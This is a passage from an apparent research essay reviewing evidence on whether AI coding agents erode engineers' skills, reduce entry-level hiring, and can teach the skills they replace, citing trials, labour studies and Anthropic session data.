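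AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included maths and reading. People did better while they had AI help, but once they had to work alone, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who hadn't used it. An engineer who takes over from a stuck agent needs persistence, because the agent has already failed at the task.

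### Whether experienced engineers lose what they know

These trials are about learning new things. None followed experienced engineers for months to see whether their existing skills declined, which is the other half of the paradox. The evidence on this is mostly what engineers say about themselves. One at Anthropic said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," while another still felt able to write critical code very well.

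Engineers may not be good judges of whether they are losing these skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Joyner and colleagues, who build on research into aviation automation and warn that people may not notice their own decline. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and a gradual loss of skill would be even harder to notice.

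*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage logs record people using skills they already have and contain very little about whether they are forming new ones. A person who succeeds with an agent every day for a year might be learning a great deal or getting steadily worse at working alone, and the logs could look the same. To find out which is happening, a company could give its engineers a debugging test without AI every few months and compare scores between those who delegate more and those who delegate less.

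### Fewer jobs for beginners

Even if today's engineers keep their skills, someone will eventually have to replace them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to study the jobs that AI affects most, such as software development and customer service. Employment in these jobs fell by 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 but held steady among experienced workers. In *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code for software, where job postings for beginners fell by 27% in four years and senior developers' pay jumped.

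Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in junior hiring AI caused. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, notes that technology companies were already cutting jobs for other reasons. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once they accounted for remote work, since many of the jobs affected by AI can also be done from home. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding jobs that can be done remotely. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes another objection, that a general hiring slowdown may hit young people hardest because they are looking for their first job.

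What employers say and do suggests that AI plays some part in reducing entry-level hiring. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that entry-level hiring is 15% lower at startups built around AI than at comparable ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder. Some beginners may find work elsewhere, since *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that smaller businesses are picking up some of the hiring.

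Beginners who do get hired may also get less useful practice. The managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* were less willing to use AI in place of an entry-level employee when the task was complex. That protects some jobs, but it leaves AI the easy tasks that beginners have traditionally learned on. An Anthropic engineer worried about having to struggle with a complicated problem without first solving a simple one.

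Beginners also learn from colleagues, which Naur thought essential for understanding a program. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff asked him or her fewer questions, but added that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If that is right, beginners may learn less about why the team built things as it did but gain general skills sooner.

A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) called this a "Catch-22" because people need experience to use AI well, but they get that experience by working without AI doing everything for them. Any shortage of experienced engineers would take years to appear, because companies that stop hiring beginners still have the senior staff they trained earlier. Companies would also be tempted to let others train beginners, since a junior engineer can leave as soon as she becomes useful.

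### Whether engineers will still need these skills

Some engineers reply that the missing skills won't matter. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most now use languages that do it for them. One Anthropic engineer said that worrying about "getting rusty" assumes coding will go back to how it was before AI, which the engineer didn't expect.

This is convincing for some skills. Few people will miss having to remember a command's exact spelling, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect such details to matter less. But they kept questions on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, so the AI group's low score is a loss in skills people still need to check an agent's work.

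The session data gives this reply some support. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Better models may be leaving fewer bugs to fix. If so, engineers need to debug less often, but they also get less practice for the times when an agent can't find the fault.

Another reply is that agents can teach the skills they displace. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 54 people in which an AI system built for teaching coding produced larger gains than an ordinary assistant. All the groups used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the system works better than learning without AI. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people took a course on Claude Code taught by Claude Code. Their average rating of their own ability to deal with an agent that had gone off track rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of five, but self-ratings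 measure confidence, which may not match ability.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building learning features into ordinary coding agents, so that people still pick up some of what they used to learn by solving problems themselves. Engineers in a hurry may turn these features off. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students knew that the agent left them with a weaker understanding and still preferred it. Anthropic's session data can't show whether agents teach people anything, because it includes no test of what people could do afterwards.

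The best evidence that knowing the subject may be enough comes from the session data. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than that group. But Anthropic had to guess people's jobs from the transcripts, and a scientist or an analyst may have years of coding experience. People outside software may also attempt easier projects, although the two groups' rates of partial success were also close (89% and 88%).

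*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), an independent study, found that knowledge of computing still helps. In the study, 100 students built small visual apps by prompting an AI, without seeing the code. Students who did better on a computer science test built better apps (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in app quality, though. The apps also required little specialist knowledge, so the study couldn't test whether such knowledge makes up for weak computing skills.

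Both kinds of knowledge would have helped at the shop. The accountant knows that the stored reports contain manual corrections and that subscribers should pay on 31 March. With an agent, the accountant might get a correct sales report without an engineer's help, and would recognise a wrong charge date at once. But preventing the wrong date would take someone who suspects that `month_end` is used elsewhere.
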